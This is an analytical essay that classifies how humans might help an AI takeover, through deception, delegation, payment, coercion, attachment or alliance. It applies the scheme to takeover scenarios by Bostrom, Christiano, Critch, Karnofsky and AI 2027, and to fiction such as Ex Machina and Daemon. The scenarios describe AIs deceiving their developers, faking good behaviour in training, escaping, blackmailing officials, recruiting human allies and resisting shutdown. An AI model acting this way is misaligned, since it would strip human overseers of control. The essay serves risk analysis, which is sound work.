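# Human Cooperation and Complicity in AI Takeover Scenarios

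## What does it mean for an AI takeover to depend on human help?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable to humans make the most consequential decisions about the future. Experts disagree about whether it could happen. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, are split. Yann LeCun has dismissed the existential threat from AI as "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously.

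The argument for worrying about AI takeover starts from the possibility that developers may build AI systems that choose their actions to promote some goal. Money and technology are useful for almost any goal, so many such systems would have a reason to acquire them. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system's goals are ones people would endorse. By the time AI outperforms people in many fields, people will probably have built it into their companies and armies, which would put it in a good position to seize more power. Bales thinks this argument is far from decisive. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

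Every AI takeover scenario includes a guess about how people will act, and these guesses are easier to compare if the terms are defined. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend and would not endorse. A helper is any person whose action or deliberate inaction makes a takeover easier, whatever the motive. Examples include a technician who installs a server for a customer he has never met and a minister who reads a warning and does nothing. An unwitting helper does not know that an AI is behind the request, or does not know what the help is for. Complicity is help from someone who knows, or could easily know, that it adds to an AI's power against other people's interests.

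The words "could easily know" matter, and criminal law makes a similar distinction. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) that hire people through online job platforms. In English law, a worker who carries out one part of a crime without knowing about the rest is an "innocent agent", someone used by whoever arranged the crime. A worker who suspects something and deliberately avoids asking may lose that protection, because wilful ignorance can count as guilty knowledge.

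The definition of takeover is broad in that it does not require AI systems to seize power. Bales uses a narrower definition, on which they must actively seize it. The choice hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters a lot for studying human help, because the narrower definition excludes the cases in which people give away the most power.

Two versions of a hypothetical case show the difference that human helpers make. In both, a company runs its data centres with an AI system that has come to aim at its own growth, which nobody intended. In the first version, everyone opposes the system. An engineer notices something odd and reports it. Her managers believe her, the company cuts the power, other firms search for copies, and the government stands ready to switch off whatever else it must. To take over, the system has to outwit or overpower all of them, starting from machines that its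 opponents own.

In the second telling, the system is identical, but it has to overpower almost no one because people help it or fail to stop it. The engineer notices something odd, but the system gives a plausible explanation and she drops the matter. The board gave it control of purchasing last year because it was good at the job and rival firms had done the same. A contractor sets up machines at a new site for his usual fee. A manager works out what is happening but keeps quiet because the system has information that would ruin him. Customers who are fond of its chat persona protest when they hear rumours of a shutdown. A senior scientist who thinks machines should succeed humanity overrides the last safeguard.

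The AI is the same in both tellings, so a storyteller can vary the amount of human help without changing the technology. Human help may also lower the capability threshold, which is the minimum ability an AI needs for a takeover to succeed, given the help and opposition it meets.

### Six forms of help

The people in the second version of the story differ in whether they know they are dealing with an AI, whether they know what their help is for, and whether they could refuse without unbearable consequences.

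A helper is deceived if a false story has misled them on either of the first two points, and coerced if they could not bear the consequences of refusing. Everybody else helps more or less freely, with a rough idea of what is going on, and can be distinguished by their reasons. Some hand over decisions because the AI makes them better or more cheaply. Others want the money, care for the AI itself, or share its goals.

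| Form | Knows it is an AI? | Knows what the help is for? | Could refuse? | Reason for helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Sometimes | No, or has a false idea of it | Yes | A false belief |
| Delegating | Yes | Knows of the transfer, perhaps not of the AI's goals | Usually, though rivals may make it costly | The AI does the work better or more cheaply |
| Paid | Sometimes | Often only their own part | Usually | Money or another reward |
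| Coerced | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not at a bearable cost | A threat |
| Attached | Yes | Sometimes, and may not mind | Yes, at an emotional cost | Care for the AI itself |
| Allied | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agreement with the AI's goals |

In a hypothetical example of deception by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quoted by the research group AI Impacts, AI systems convince people that it is safe to deploy them widely, then use the positions they gain to disempower humans. The people who approve that deployment are deceived helpers. Delegation is familiar to many programmers. Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) describes a programmer who gives an AI the general aim and accepts whatever it proposes with a keystroke, unless he can tell in two seconds that the proposal is insane.

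Krook's example of payment is RentAHuman, a website on which AI agents post jobs for people. In February 2026, one agent advertised for someone to meet its user at a door in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. His example of coercion comes from an experiment in which an AI system threatened to leak information about a user's affair.

Attachment is harder to illustrate. Krook describes Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man with a mental illness who in 2021 told his companion chatbot about a crime he was planning. The chatbot encouraged him, and the judge found that its words were part of the reason he went ahead. But the plan was Chail's own and the chatbot had nothing to gain, so he was not a helper in the sense defined above. The case is evidence only that a person may give great weight to the words of an AI he is attached to. Finally, an allied helper might be a developer who releases a system because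 he believes it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence, a view called successionism.

These forms can overlap. A worker paid to do a harmless-looking piece of a harmful plan is also deceived. Ngo also imagines personal assistants that manipulate their users' emotions, feed them biased information and receive ever more important tasks from them, until the assistants effectively control large organisations. A user could be attached to such an assistant, deceived by it and delegating to it at the same time. People who delegate can also be deceived about what their choices are. Benjamin Boudreaux, the policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), uses "agenda control" to describe a situation in which people still vote but an AI has selected the options, so they never learn what it left out.

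When two labels could fit the same helper, the better one usually depends on what would have made that person stop. A deceived helper would stop after learning the truth, a coerced helper would stop if protected from the threat, and a paid helper might stop for a better offer. An ally would keep helping in all three cases.

### How earlier classifications treat human help

Most existing classifications of AI danger have no separate category for human help. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy as sorting dangers mainly by stage (before or after a system goes into use) and by whether the cause lies inside or outside the system. A human helper would be grouped with all other outside causes.

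Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, comes much closer. His table of the ways an AI could gain autonomy includes voluntary release as well as escape. Its keepers might release it for profit or under competitive pressure, for criminal or terrorist ends, or on ethical or philosophical grounds. They might also do so because they are desperate, for instance if they are otherwise close to death, or because they are confident that the system is too weak to do harm or that its values are good. He adds an AI that is "confined but effectively in control", a case of delegation turning into coercion. Officially it only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. Release and advice explain only how the AI becomes free. Sotala largely leaves out what people might do for it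 afterwards, except where he includes social manipulation among the AI's capabilities.

A 2021 comparison of seven prominent AI takeover scenarios distinguishes them using only three variables: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and what misaligned goals the systems have and how they acquired them. It also lists other variables, including competitive pressure, when the takeover becomes irreversible, and whether the AI systems cooperate with one another, but it does not list whether people cooperate with the AI systems.

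The follow-up to that comparison came closer, because two of the four characteristics it examined are social. "Crucial decisions" are identifiable human choices that lead to the takeover, such as releasing a system, automating much of the economy or responding weakly to warning signs. "Competitive pressures", which the first comparison had listed only among its further variables, are incentives to keep deploying AI despite the danger. Together they cover delegation well, and much deliberate inaction. But the follow-up focuses on governments and companies that make mistakes, and has no obvious place for a frightened manager or a devoted user. Under one of its rules, a scenario becomes less plausible as the number of decisions that must all go wrong increases, and the same is true of helpers. The second telling above used six helpers, and if it needed all of them, it would be much less plausible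 than a story in which any one of several thousand people would be enough.

At least one essay is about willing traitors, though its author presented it as half an April Fools' joke. It distinguishes an AI that acts alone, an AI that manipulates people who would oppose it if they knew its aim, and an AI with human enablers. The enablers are either "rationalists", who share the AI's goals, or "believers" or "friends", who care for the AI and will support whatever it wants. The table calls these allied and attached helpers, respectively. The author worries more about the believers, arguing that an AI could find many lonely and capable people and that they would be hard to detect. This is conjecture, and the essay doesn't estimate how many such people there are, which its author concedes is the important part. It also says little about money.

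The more recent *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sorts the ways a catastrophe could begin into autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. These categories still don't clearly cover a person who knowingly assists a misaligned system. That case falls somewhere between the first two, because the system has human help but is not the helper's tool.

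The omission also appears in safety practice. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) with British guidance on insiders, who can do harm through their authorised access. The safety case assumed that the AI was misaligned and relied on monitoring and controls to catch its actions. It did not cover the possibility that the AI might influence employees or open the company's systems to another malign actor. The paper concludes that the risk can be "a witting or unwitting collaboration between AI and humans".

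### AI takeover and human takeover

AI could also be the helper, if a head of state or company chief used obedient AI systems to seize power. This danger is similar enough to AI takeover that the two are easy to confuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes both in three steps, starting with the development of superhuman AI. In an AI takeover, the AI is then misaligned and power-seeking, and it seizes power for itself, whereas in an AI-enabled coup a small group controls the AI, which seizes power for the group. Many of the same safeguards help against both, including auditing AI systems, monitoring what they do, and preventing insiders from tampering with their training. However, solving alignment alone might replace one danger with the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma, since misaligned AI may disempower humanity, while aligned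 AI gives people so much power that plausibly no human can be trusted with it.

Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The term does not apply if even one human dictator makes those decisions on a whim, though the dictator's subjects may see little difference. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains why they might. Control always belongs to some particular party, and a government can gain it at its people's expense, although everyone can also lose it together. The distinction also doesn't determine which kind of takeover is worse. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* tentatively judges AI takeover the less bad of the two, arguing that people willing to seize the world are likely to be worse than average and that developers train AI systems to be decent. It also grants that future training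 may reward productivity more than kindness.

In doubtful cases, whether a takeover is human or AI depends on who could still stop whom. Suppose a general takes over a country with the help of AI systems. If he could order them to stand down and they would have to comply, the takeover is human. If they could remove him and he could not remove them, it is an AI takeover and the general is a helper, perhaps without knowing it. Usurpers would have trouble telling which it is. The general needs the AI systems because most people oppose his plan, so he can hardly ask those people to monitor the systems for him.

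People can keep formal authority without making the decisions themselves. Kokotajlo distinguishes two things that people may hand over to an AI. In a "trust-handoff", they let the AI reach a position from which it could ruin them, and rely on it not to. In a "decision-handoff", the AI makes the decisions in practice, even if a human still signs them. He compares the second to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but the Vizier's thinking is the better guide to whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour.

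Whether the Vizier has taken over depends on what would happen if the king said no. If the king has no other ministers and has forgotten how to read a treaty, his refusal would have no effect. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Boudreaux, writing for RAND, gives three reasons these safeguards might fail: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from every structure that depends on it would be very costly.

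One reader of Kokotajlo's draft objected that trust-handoff is hard to define. Employees acting together could destroy almost any company, and the working class could expropriate its shareholders, yet nobody would say that the shareholders have handed over their trust. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and admitted that it left him dissatisfied with his terms. The objection works well against treating every dangerous dependence as a takeover. It works less well against the test of who could stop whom, because shareholders can still dismiss workers, go to court and call the police. An AI takeover requires that people have lost their equivalents of all these powers.

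Humans may lose control well before anyone notices. An AI could leave a human ruler in office for years because foreign governments prefer to negotiate with a person. If the ruler could no longer remove the AI, the takeover would have happened when he lost that ability.

The test works least well where an AI has changed what people want. Bales mentions AI systems that steer civilisation indirectly by shaping human beliefs and preferences. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. Imagine a cabinet that could still switch off its AI adviser but, after three years of its briefings, sees no reason to. Whether the cabinet is in charge depends on whether its members would have reached the same opinion without the adviser, which by then may be impossible to establish.

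## What do the best-known takeover scenarios assume about people?

People usually write takeover scenarios to explain how an AI could win, and they mention its human helpers in passing. To understand the helpers' role, we can ask of each scenario who helps, in which of the six forms, at what step, whether the plot would fail without them, and what happens to the people who resist.

### An AI that can manage alone

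The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the classic takeover story in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for a reading group on the book, divides the story into four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and rapidly becomes far more capable. Next comes "covert preparation", in which it settles on a long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly.

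Bostrom's scenario requires help only from the researchers, who build the AI and leave it running because its pretence deceives them. After that it needs little help from anyone, because Bostrom gives it "superpowers" in fields such as hacking and making money, by which he means abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. It might still use human allies, but it could win without them. It also avoids any attempt that people might detect in time, so there is hardly any resistance.

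Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a more detailed story of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on 200,000 specialised chips for sixteen hours and sets it mathematics problems. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, but doesn't, because a proof would attract attention. It shapes its reasoning so that Galvanic's next round of training will strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep. Galvanic always makes smaller versions of its successful models. When it does this with Sable, copies of Sable break into the company's systems and replace the smaller model with their own version.

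Galvanic's staff are deceived helpers. They train Sable further and produce the small version because they think both serve the company. Their precautions against escape worked on earlier models but fail on this one. Still, Sable relies on the staff very little, and it breaks in at a point where another AI might have talked an engineer into helping. These passages cover only Sable's dealings with its developer, so they don't indicate whom it might recruit elsewhere.

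### People who hand over control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that catastrophe probably won't come from a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. The first part of his essay starts from the problem that some goals are much harder to measure than others. For example, it is easier to find out whether an advertisement persuaded Bob to vote for Alice than whether anyone helped him decide if he should. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies to reach any target people can measure. Companies will use it to raise profits, and police forces will use it to lower reported crime. He expects that in time the pursuit of these targets will shape society more than human intentions do.

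In Christiano's story of gradual disempowerment, almost everyone helps by delegating to AI. No AI ever seizes power, so the outcome depends on this delegation. Deception develops later from the same process. For example, investors who want to do some good with their profits end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have had an impact. Some people resist, but Christiano expects popular reform movements to be poorly directed and states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily.

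The second part of the essay adds AI systems that want influence, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Such a system would do well in training because that is how it gains influence. If people give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that wants power. People keep deploying these systems until society could not recover if many failed at once. Then, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, the systems stop behaving as intended. In a bloodless version, military leaders issue an order and nothing happens.

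This scenario also requires delegation, but here deception begins early. Christiano remarks in brackets that the breakdown might be hard to distinguish from an ordinary conflict, because many humans are likely to be "sympathetic to AI systems". He doesn't develop the thought, and his scenario works without these sympathizers.

Deception matters much less in the "Production Web", a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Managers find that new software can do almost all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Within a few years the most automated companies trade mainly with one another, and their human workers have left with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to show in court that the companies are doing harm. Company boards can no longer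 tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live, such as drinking water and farmland.

Critch tells his takeover story three times, changing who automates what and when, to show that these details hardly affect the outcome. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and follow whoever happens to be in front. Similarly, a manager who refuses automation software only loses business to one who accepts it.

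Critch's plot requires help from many people but not from anyone in particular, so a few refusals would not stop it. It depends on competition, and would end early if companies and governments could agree to limit that competition. In the third version, some people ask their governments to shut the companies down. By then, the governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive, so they leave the companies alone.

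### Recruiting allies

Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest account of recruitment in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He asks only whether AI systems could defeat humans, leaving aside why they would try. He assumes they are no smarter than humans, so their advantage has to come from numbers.

He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to pay for more.

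All these copies would run on machines that people own. If their plan became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property they control where they can safely run servers and build things.

Karnofsky imagines AIs recruiting human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail or other threats, and genuine promises that the AIs will probably end up in charge somehow and "we'll treat you better when we do". The allies would receive valuable inventions and instructions for making a lot of money, and in return they would rent servers and acquire property for a headquarters for the AIs. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might find it very hard to detect the danger or respond to it.

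In his account, the AIs might also use threats to gain the cooperation of political leaders, or of chief executives whose companies run many AIs. A government might agree to help defend the AIs' headquarters. Other people might manufacture robots with hidden back doors, knowingly or not. Eventually the headquarters could have enough weapons and human allies that people would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

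Under the six forms, most of the people Karnofsky calls allies are deceived, coerced or paid helpers rather than allied ones. Those the AI tricks are deceived, those it blackmails are coerced, and those who accept inventions, money or a promise of good treatment after the takeover are paid. His list includes nobody who helps out of affection for the AI or because they think it ought to win. One of the objections he answers is that an AI victory might be fine because AIs have rights too, but he doesn't suggest that AIs might recruit the people who say so.

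His AIs might not need human recruits. They might hide on a company's servers and fake evidence that they are doing useful work, or rent servers by posing as ordinary customers. If people have already put AI in charge of enough drones, the AIs might be able to defend territory from the start.

Recruits matter more in a second version of Karnofsky's story, in which people are cautious and run only a few AIs. One AI breaks into enough servers to make some copies of itself and finds a handful of human allies, who end up running a huge number of AIs for it. Karnofsky thinks this world is in many ways more dangerous, because a lot of computing power is available and few other AIs compete for it. A few recruits could make up for much of the help the AI loses when people don't deploy AIs widely.

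### Officials who trust the AI, and governments that host it

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), probably has the widest range of human helpers. Researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. The government and the company form an Oversight Committee to decide whether to keep using the model. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it.

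Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful. It advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, and quietly trades favours among them. Most of them talk to it for hours every day, and the prospect of losing it feels partly like "being abandoned by your best friend". Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move to new industrial zones for very high salaries and build factories under Agent-5's direction. The scenario mentions blackmail once, as something Agent-5 may have used against one stubborn official. In 2030 a successor that Agent-5 designed with its Chinese counterpart kills nearly everyone.

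Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the story in *AI 2027* doesn't require superhuman persuasion, and would still make sense if its AI, Agent-5, were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This strong claim about people assumes that many powerful people already want to trust the AI and have other things to worry about, above all China. The team's summary of the scenario says that wide deployment is "what the humans wanted to do anyways".

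In AI 2027, the AI takeover would fail without human help, at least until the end of 2027. Humans stay in control in the alternative "slowdown" ending, which branches off at the committee's decision. Two votes the other way would have reversed the committee's majority. Even after Agent-5 arrives, people could probably still shut it down if they tried, but the critics have made several predictions that didn't come true, and hardly anyone listens to them now.

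The forecasters have since changed their dates several times. They originally considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. By January 2026, as the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in about 2034. They then moved back towards earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the team's timelines slightly again. These revisions change when the scenario might happen, but not the role people play in it.

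*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a scenario its author developed with the same team, changes that part. It gives OpenBrain two close American rivals and lets Agent-4 fight back when it expects a shutdown. Agent-4 allows Chinese hackers to steal a copy of it, and the hackers don't realise they had inside help. After both America and China shut it down, it spreads copies of itself across the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that America shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. It offers them military and technological help and, where a leader seems open to it, personal gain.

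More than a dozen governments accept the offer, including those of Brazil, India and Russia. They know what the AI is and that American testers judged it more likely than not to be misaligned. Criminal and terrorist groups use it too. America partly succeeds in resisting by threatening the hosts with sanctions and offering other countries computing power and a more trustworthy AI, which many accept. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they bargain. They get three quarters of outer space, and America's AI, which is aligned, keeps the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The White House accepts the arrangement and keeps it secret.

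The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader objected that the scenario assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's way of thinking by 2028.

### The scenarios side by side

| Scenario | Who helps, and when | Forms of help | Would it fail without help? | Resistance |
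|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Researchers, until the AI can act alone | Deceived | Not once the AI has improved itself | Hardly begins |
| Sable (its dealings with Galvanic only) | The developer's staff, during training | Deceived | Probably not, as Sable can also break in | Precautions against escape fail |
| Christiano, part 1 | Almost everyone, throughout | Delegating, later deceived | Yes | Reformers aim badly and cautious states fall behind |
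| Christiano, part 2 | Everyone who deploys the systems; sympathisers after the breakdown | Delegating, deceived, perhaps attached or allied | Yes without delegation, no without sympathisers | Too late, and orders have no effect |
| Critch's Production Web | Managers, boards, banks and governments, throughout | Delegating, later perhaps coerced | Yes, but no single refusal matters | Shutdown would mean civil war |
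| Karnofsky | Companies that deploy AI; recruits when the AIs need safe property | Delegating, deceived, coerced, paid | Perhaps not, as the AIs have other options | People hesitate to attack |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Company leaders and officials from the vote onwards; workers during the build-up | Delegating, deceived, paid, attached, perhaps coerced | Yes, until about the end of 2027 | Critics lose the vote, then their credibility |
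| *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* | Hackers at the escape; governments and criminals afterwards | Delegating, deceived, paid, coerced | The takeover fails even with help | Partly works and forces a deal |

Several of these entries are debatable. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* knowingly gives Agent-4 more power, which is delegation, but its members are also deceived about Agent-4's goals. They have heard the case for stopping, and four of them find it convincing. Whether the other six are complicit depends on how easily they could have known the truth, and the evidence they have is inconclusive.

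The spies in the same story are harder to classify. Early in 2027 China steals an older OpenBrain model with help from an insider who may be "friendly, coerced, or unwitting". That insider is working for China, and the stolen model isn't plotting anything. But the theft intensifies the race, which is the main argument for keeping Agent-4. The table leaves the insider out because a definition of "helper" broad enough to include them would also include nearly everyone who speeds up AI development, and so would be of little use.

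The people who depend on the companies in Critch's scenario start by delegating and end up unable to survive without what the companies provide. This fits the definition of coercion, except that nobody has threatened them. In the 2026 scenario, the White House is threatened, and it knowingly signs away most of the future as a result. It is unclear whether this counts as an AI takeover, because misaligned AIs gain control of most of space while people and an aligned AI keep the Earth.

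Delegation and deception are the most common forms. Deception appears in every scenario except perhaps the Production Web, and delegation in all but the two that centre on a single dominant AI. Payment and coercion each have a clear role in only two or three. Attachment is clear only in *AI 2027*, where one American in ten considers an AI a close friend even before Agent-5 appears. No scenario has a definite allied helper. The closest example in *AI 2027* is an activist who wants to free OpenBrain's model, but the safety team invented him to test the model.

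These counts are weak evidence about what would happen, because they record what a small group of writers found worth imagining, and the writers influenced one another. Karnofsky refers readers to Christiano's essay for a fuller version of his own main story, and one team worked on two of the eight scenarios. Allied helpers may be missing because they are unlikely, or because a traitor would make the danger look like a problem with people, when most of these writers wanted to show that AI is dangerous even if nobody wants it to win.

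Slow takeover scenarios generally depend on more human cooperation than fast ones. Christiano and Critch both describe scenarios in which people keep deploying AI for years while warnings accumulate, so they have to explain why people would do that. Bostrom's scenario requires a few researchers to be fooled for a while.

*AI 2027* is also a fast story, in which AI goes from matching the best programmers to surpassing humans at everything between March and December of one year. Yet many people in it help the AI, so speed is not the whole explanation. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup as soon as the government trusts it. It waits because people might still manage to switch it off, and their help makes a takeover less risky. Its successor has no rival left but also waits, and most people conclude that the alignment problem has been solved.

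## Who helps the machine in fiction, from Colossus to Daemon?

None of the best-known takeover scenarios has a definite allied helper, and only one clearly has people who help an AI because they are fond of it. Fiction has plenty of both. A play or film needs characters with motives, so novelists and screenwriters tend to dwell on who helped the machine and why, questions the scenario writers pass over.

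### Sympathy

The word "robot" comes from Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play that premiered in 1921. Its robots are artificial workers made of organic matter in an island factory. Helena arrives on behalf of a league that wants to free them, and marries the general manager. Ten years later a robot named Radius smashes some statues, and the factory's rules require his destruction. He tells Helena, "I want to be master over people." She calls him mad, then writes a note asking her husband to spare him.

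Radius later leads the revolt that wipes out humanity. In Act III of the Standard Ebooks edition, during the siege of the factory, one of the managers takes aim at him and Helena begs the man not to shoot. She also confesses that she asked the factory's Dr Gall to make some robots more human, because she thought robots more like people could not hate them. Gall did it in secret, and admits of the revolt that he was "bound to reckon with such a possibility".

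It isn't clear that their help mattered. Busman, who keeps the company's accounts, works out that Gall changed only a few hundred robots, or about one in a million, which he calls "of no consequence whatsoever". He blames the number of robots and the customers who kept ordering them. The play's history supports him. When American workers attacked the robots, people gave the robots guns to use against the workers. Governments then bought robot soldiers, and manufacturers ordered robots "like mad". Nobody dared to propose stopping because, as Gall puts it, "People would stone him to death." But Busman overlooks that Radius is one of the altered robots, and even a few hundred could matter a great deal if the others follow them.

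The humans electrify the fence, which holds until the power station falls. They agree to offer the secret formula for making robots in exchange for their lives, but Helena burnt it that morning, hoping to close the factory. Busman tries to buy the robots off with half a billion in cash and dies on the fence. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, then find that they can't make more robots without the formula and beg him to work it out again.

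In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), the sympathiser is a young programmer, Caleb. His employer, Nathan, invites him to a remote house to judge the intelligence of Ava, a robot with a woman's face. Ava can't open the doors herself. Caleb is attracted to her, and when he learns that Nathan means to replace her with a newer model, he secretly reprograms the locks so she can escape. Nathan reveals that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to get out. Ava gets out, kills Nathan with the help of another robot, and leaves Caleb locked in the house.

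Caleb knows that Ava is an AI and that she wants to escape, but he is wrong about what she feels for him. The truth would probably have stopped him, whereas Helena saved Radius even after he told her that he wanted to rule people. Both are attached helpers, but exposing the machine's lies would have been a defence only against Caleb's kind of help.

### Fear

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American president willingly gives a computer irrevocable control of the country's nuclear missiles, expecting an unemotional machine to keep the peace. Colossus detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and asks for a link to it, and both governments agree. When they become alarmed and cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other's country, and the governments hurriedly restore the link.

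People come to help Colossus because it could destroy a city if they refuse. It needs them for physical work, since it has no hands. In the film, Soviet agents murder Guardian's designer because the computers threaten Moscow. Other people execute the programmers who try to overload Colossus, and it orders people to build an even larger computer complex on Crete, whose half a million inhabitants will have to leave. The helpers know what they are serving, and some resist. Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, pretends to have an affair with a colleague so that they can plot in private, and the two governments start to disarm the missiles under cover of maintenance. Colossus notices and detonates two missiles as a lesson.

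Colossus can threaten people only because they gave it the missiles, so the best time to resist was before they did, when no one yet had a reason to. In Jones's sequels, Martians eventually disable it because they want half of the Earth's oxygen.

### Pay, status and belonging

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI named Wintermute wants to merge with its other half, but an agency called the Turing Registry enforces legal limits on what AIs may do. Wintermute needs people to get into a villa in orbit and make one of its owners speak a password.

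In William Gibson's Neuromancer, the AI Wintermute first builds a new personality, "Armitage", over the mind of a traumatised former officer. Armitage recruits Case, a hacker who can no longer work because his last employer damaged his nervous system. Armitage pays for the cure, but also has a slow poison put into Case's body to stop him from backing out. Case is therefore both paid and coerced, and at first he is also deceived, because he doesn't know he is working for an AI. He and Molly, a mercenary on the team, investigate their employer and continue with the job after they find out.

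Wintermute's recruits give it a lot of trouble. Armitage's old personality resurfaces, and Wintermute kills him. Another recruit changes sides during the job. The merger still succeeds, although the result isn't obviously a takeover. The new AI spans all of cyberspace, but Case goes back to hacking and the world seems to carry on much as before.

Daniel Suarez tells a much fuller story of recruitment in *Daemon*, which he self-published in 2006, and its sequel *Freedom™* (2010). Matthew Sobol, a game designer dying of brain cancer, leaves behind a program that has no general intelligence but starts up when his obituary appears and carries out his plans for a new social order. Its first victims are two programmers who helped to build it without knowing what it was for. It then secretly takes over hundreds of companies, which gives it money and computing power, but it can't build a vehicle,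 infiltrate an office or charm a television audience, so it recruits people to do these things.

The Daemon offers each recruit something they lack. Brian Gragg, an identity thief and obsessive gamer, gets in by beating a hidden level of one of Sobol's games and becomes one of the Daemon's most powerful operatives, under the name Loki. Anji Anderson, a reporter who has just lost her job after years of trivial assignments, gets important stories and in return spreads the Daemon's propaganda. Charles Mosely, a convicted killer, gets out of prison. He asks only that the Daemon find and protect his missing son, and it places the boy with a family of its operatives. This is a generous reward, but it would also make it very hard for Mosely to leave.

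Other people in the story have less choice. Many companies obey because the Daemon could destroy them. It frames the detective Peter Sebeck for inventing the whole thing as a hoax. The American government knows he is innocent but rushes to execute him to protect the companies the Daemon has infected. The Daemon fakes his death and sends him on a quest to show that humanity deserves its freedom.

In the sequel, the network also attracts respectable people. Hank Fossen, an Iowa farmer, is fighting a lawsuit from a seed company. His daughter, who has joined the network, tells him its legal protection will end the lawsuit. Whole towns join because the network improves residents' lives. Jon Ross, a hacker who fought the Daemon in the first book, joins because he fears both the authorities and members like Loki, and hopes to turn the network to good ends. Ross doesn't fit neatly into any of the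 six forms of help. He is closest to an ally, but he might well stop helping if he thought someone decent could beat the Daemon.

Status and belonging are also hard to classify. They count as payment because they are rewards, but the Daemon doesn't have to supply them itself. Its members hold ranks, as in an online game, and rate one another's conduct. When Loki massacres people at an enemy base, including civilians, the other members rate him so badly that he loses nearly all of his power. If the Daemon's money ran out, its members would still have their friends, reputations and towns, so a government would have to offer more than higher pay to win them back.

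Nearly all of the resistance fails. An FBI team storms Sobol's house, and only one agent survives. Loki destroys the government's task force from inside. In the sequel, a general and his corporate allies try to seize control of the Daemon through a flaw in its code, but Sobol planted the flaw as a trap, and the Daemon wipes out their fortunes. Sebeck eventually decides that the Daemon isn't a threat.

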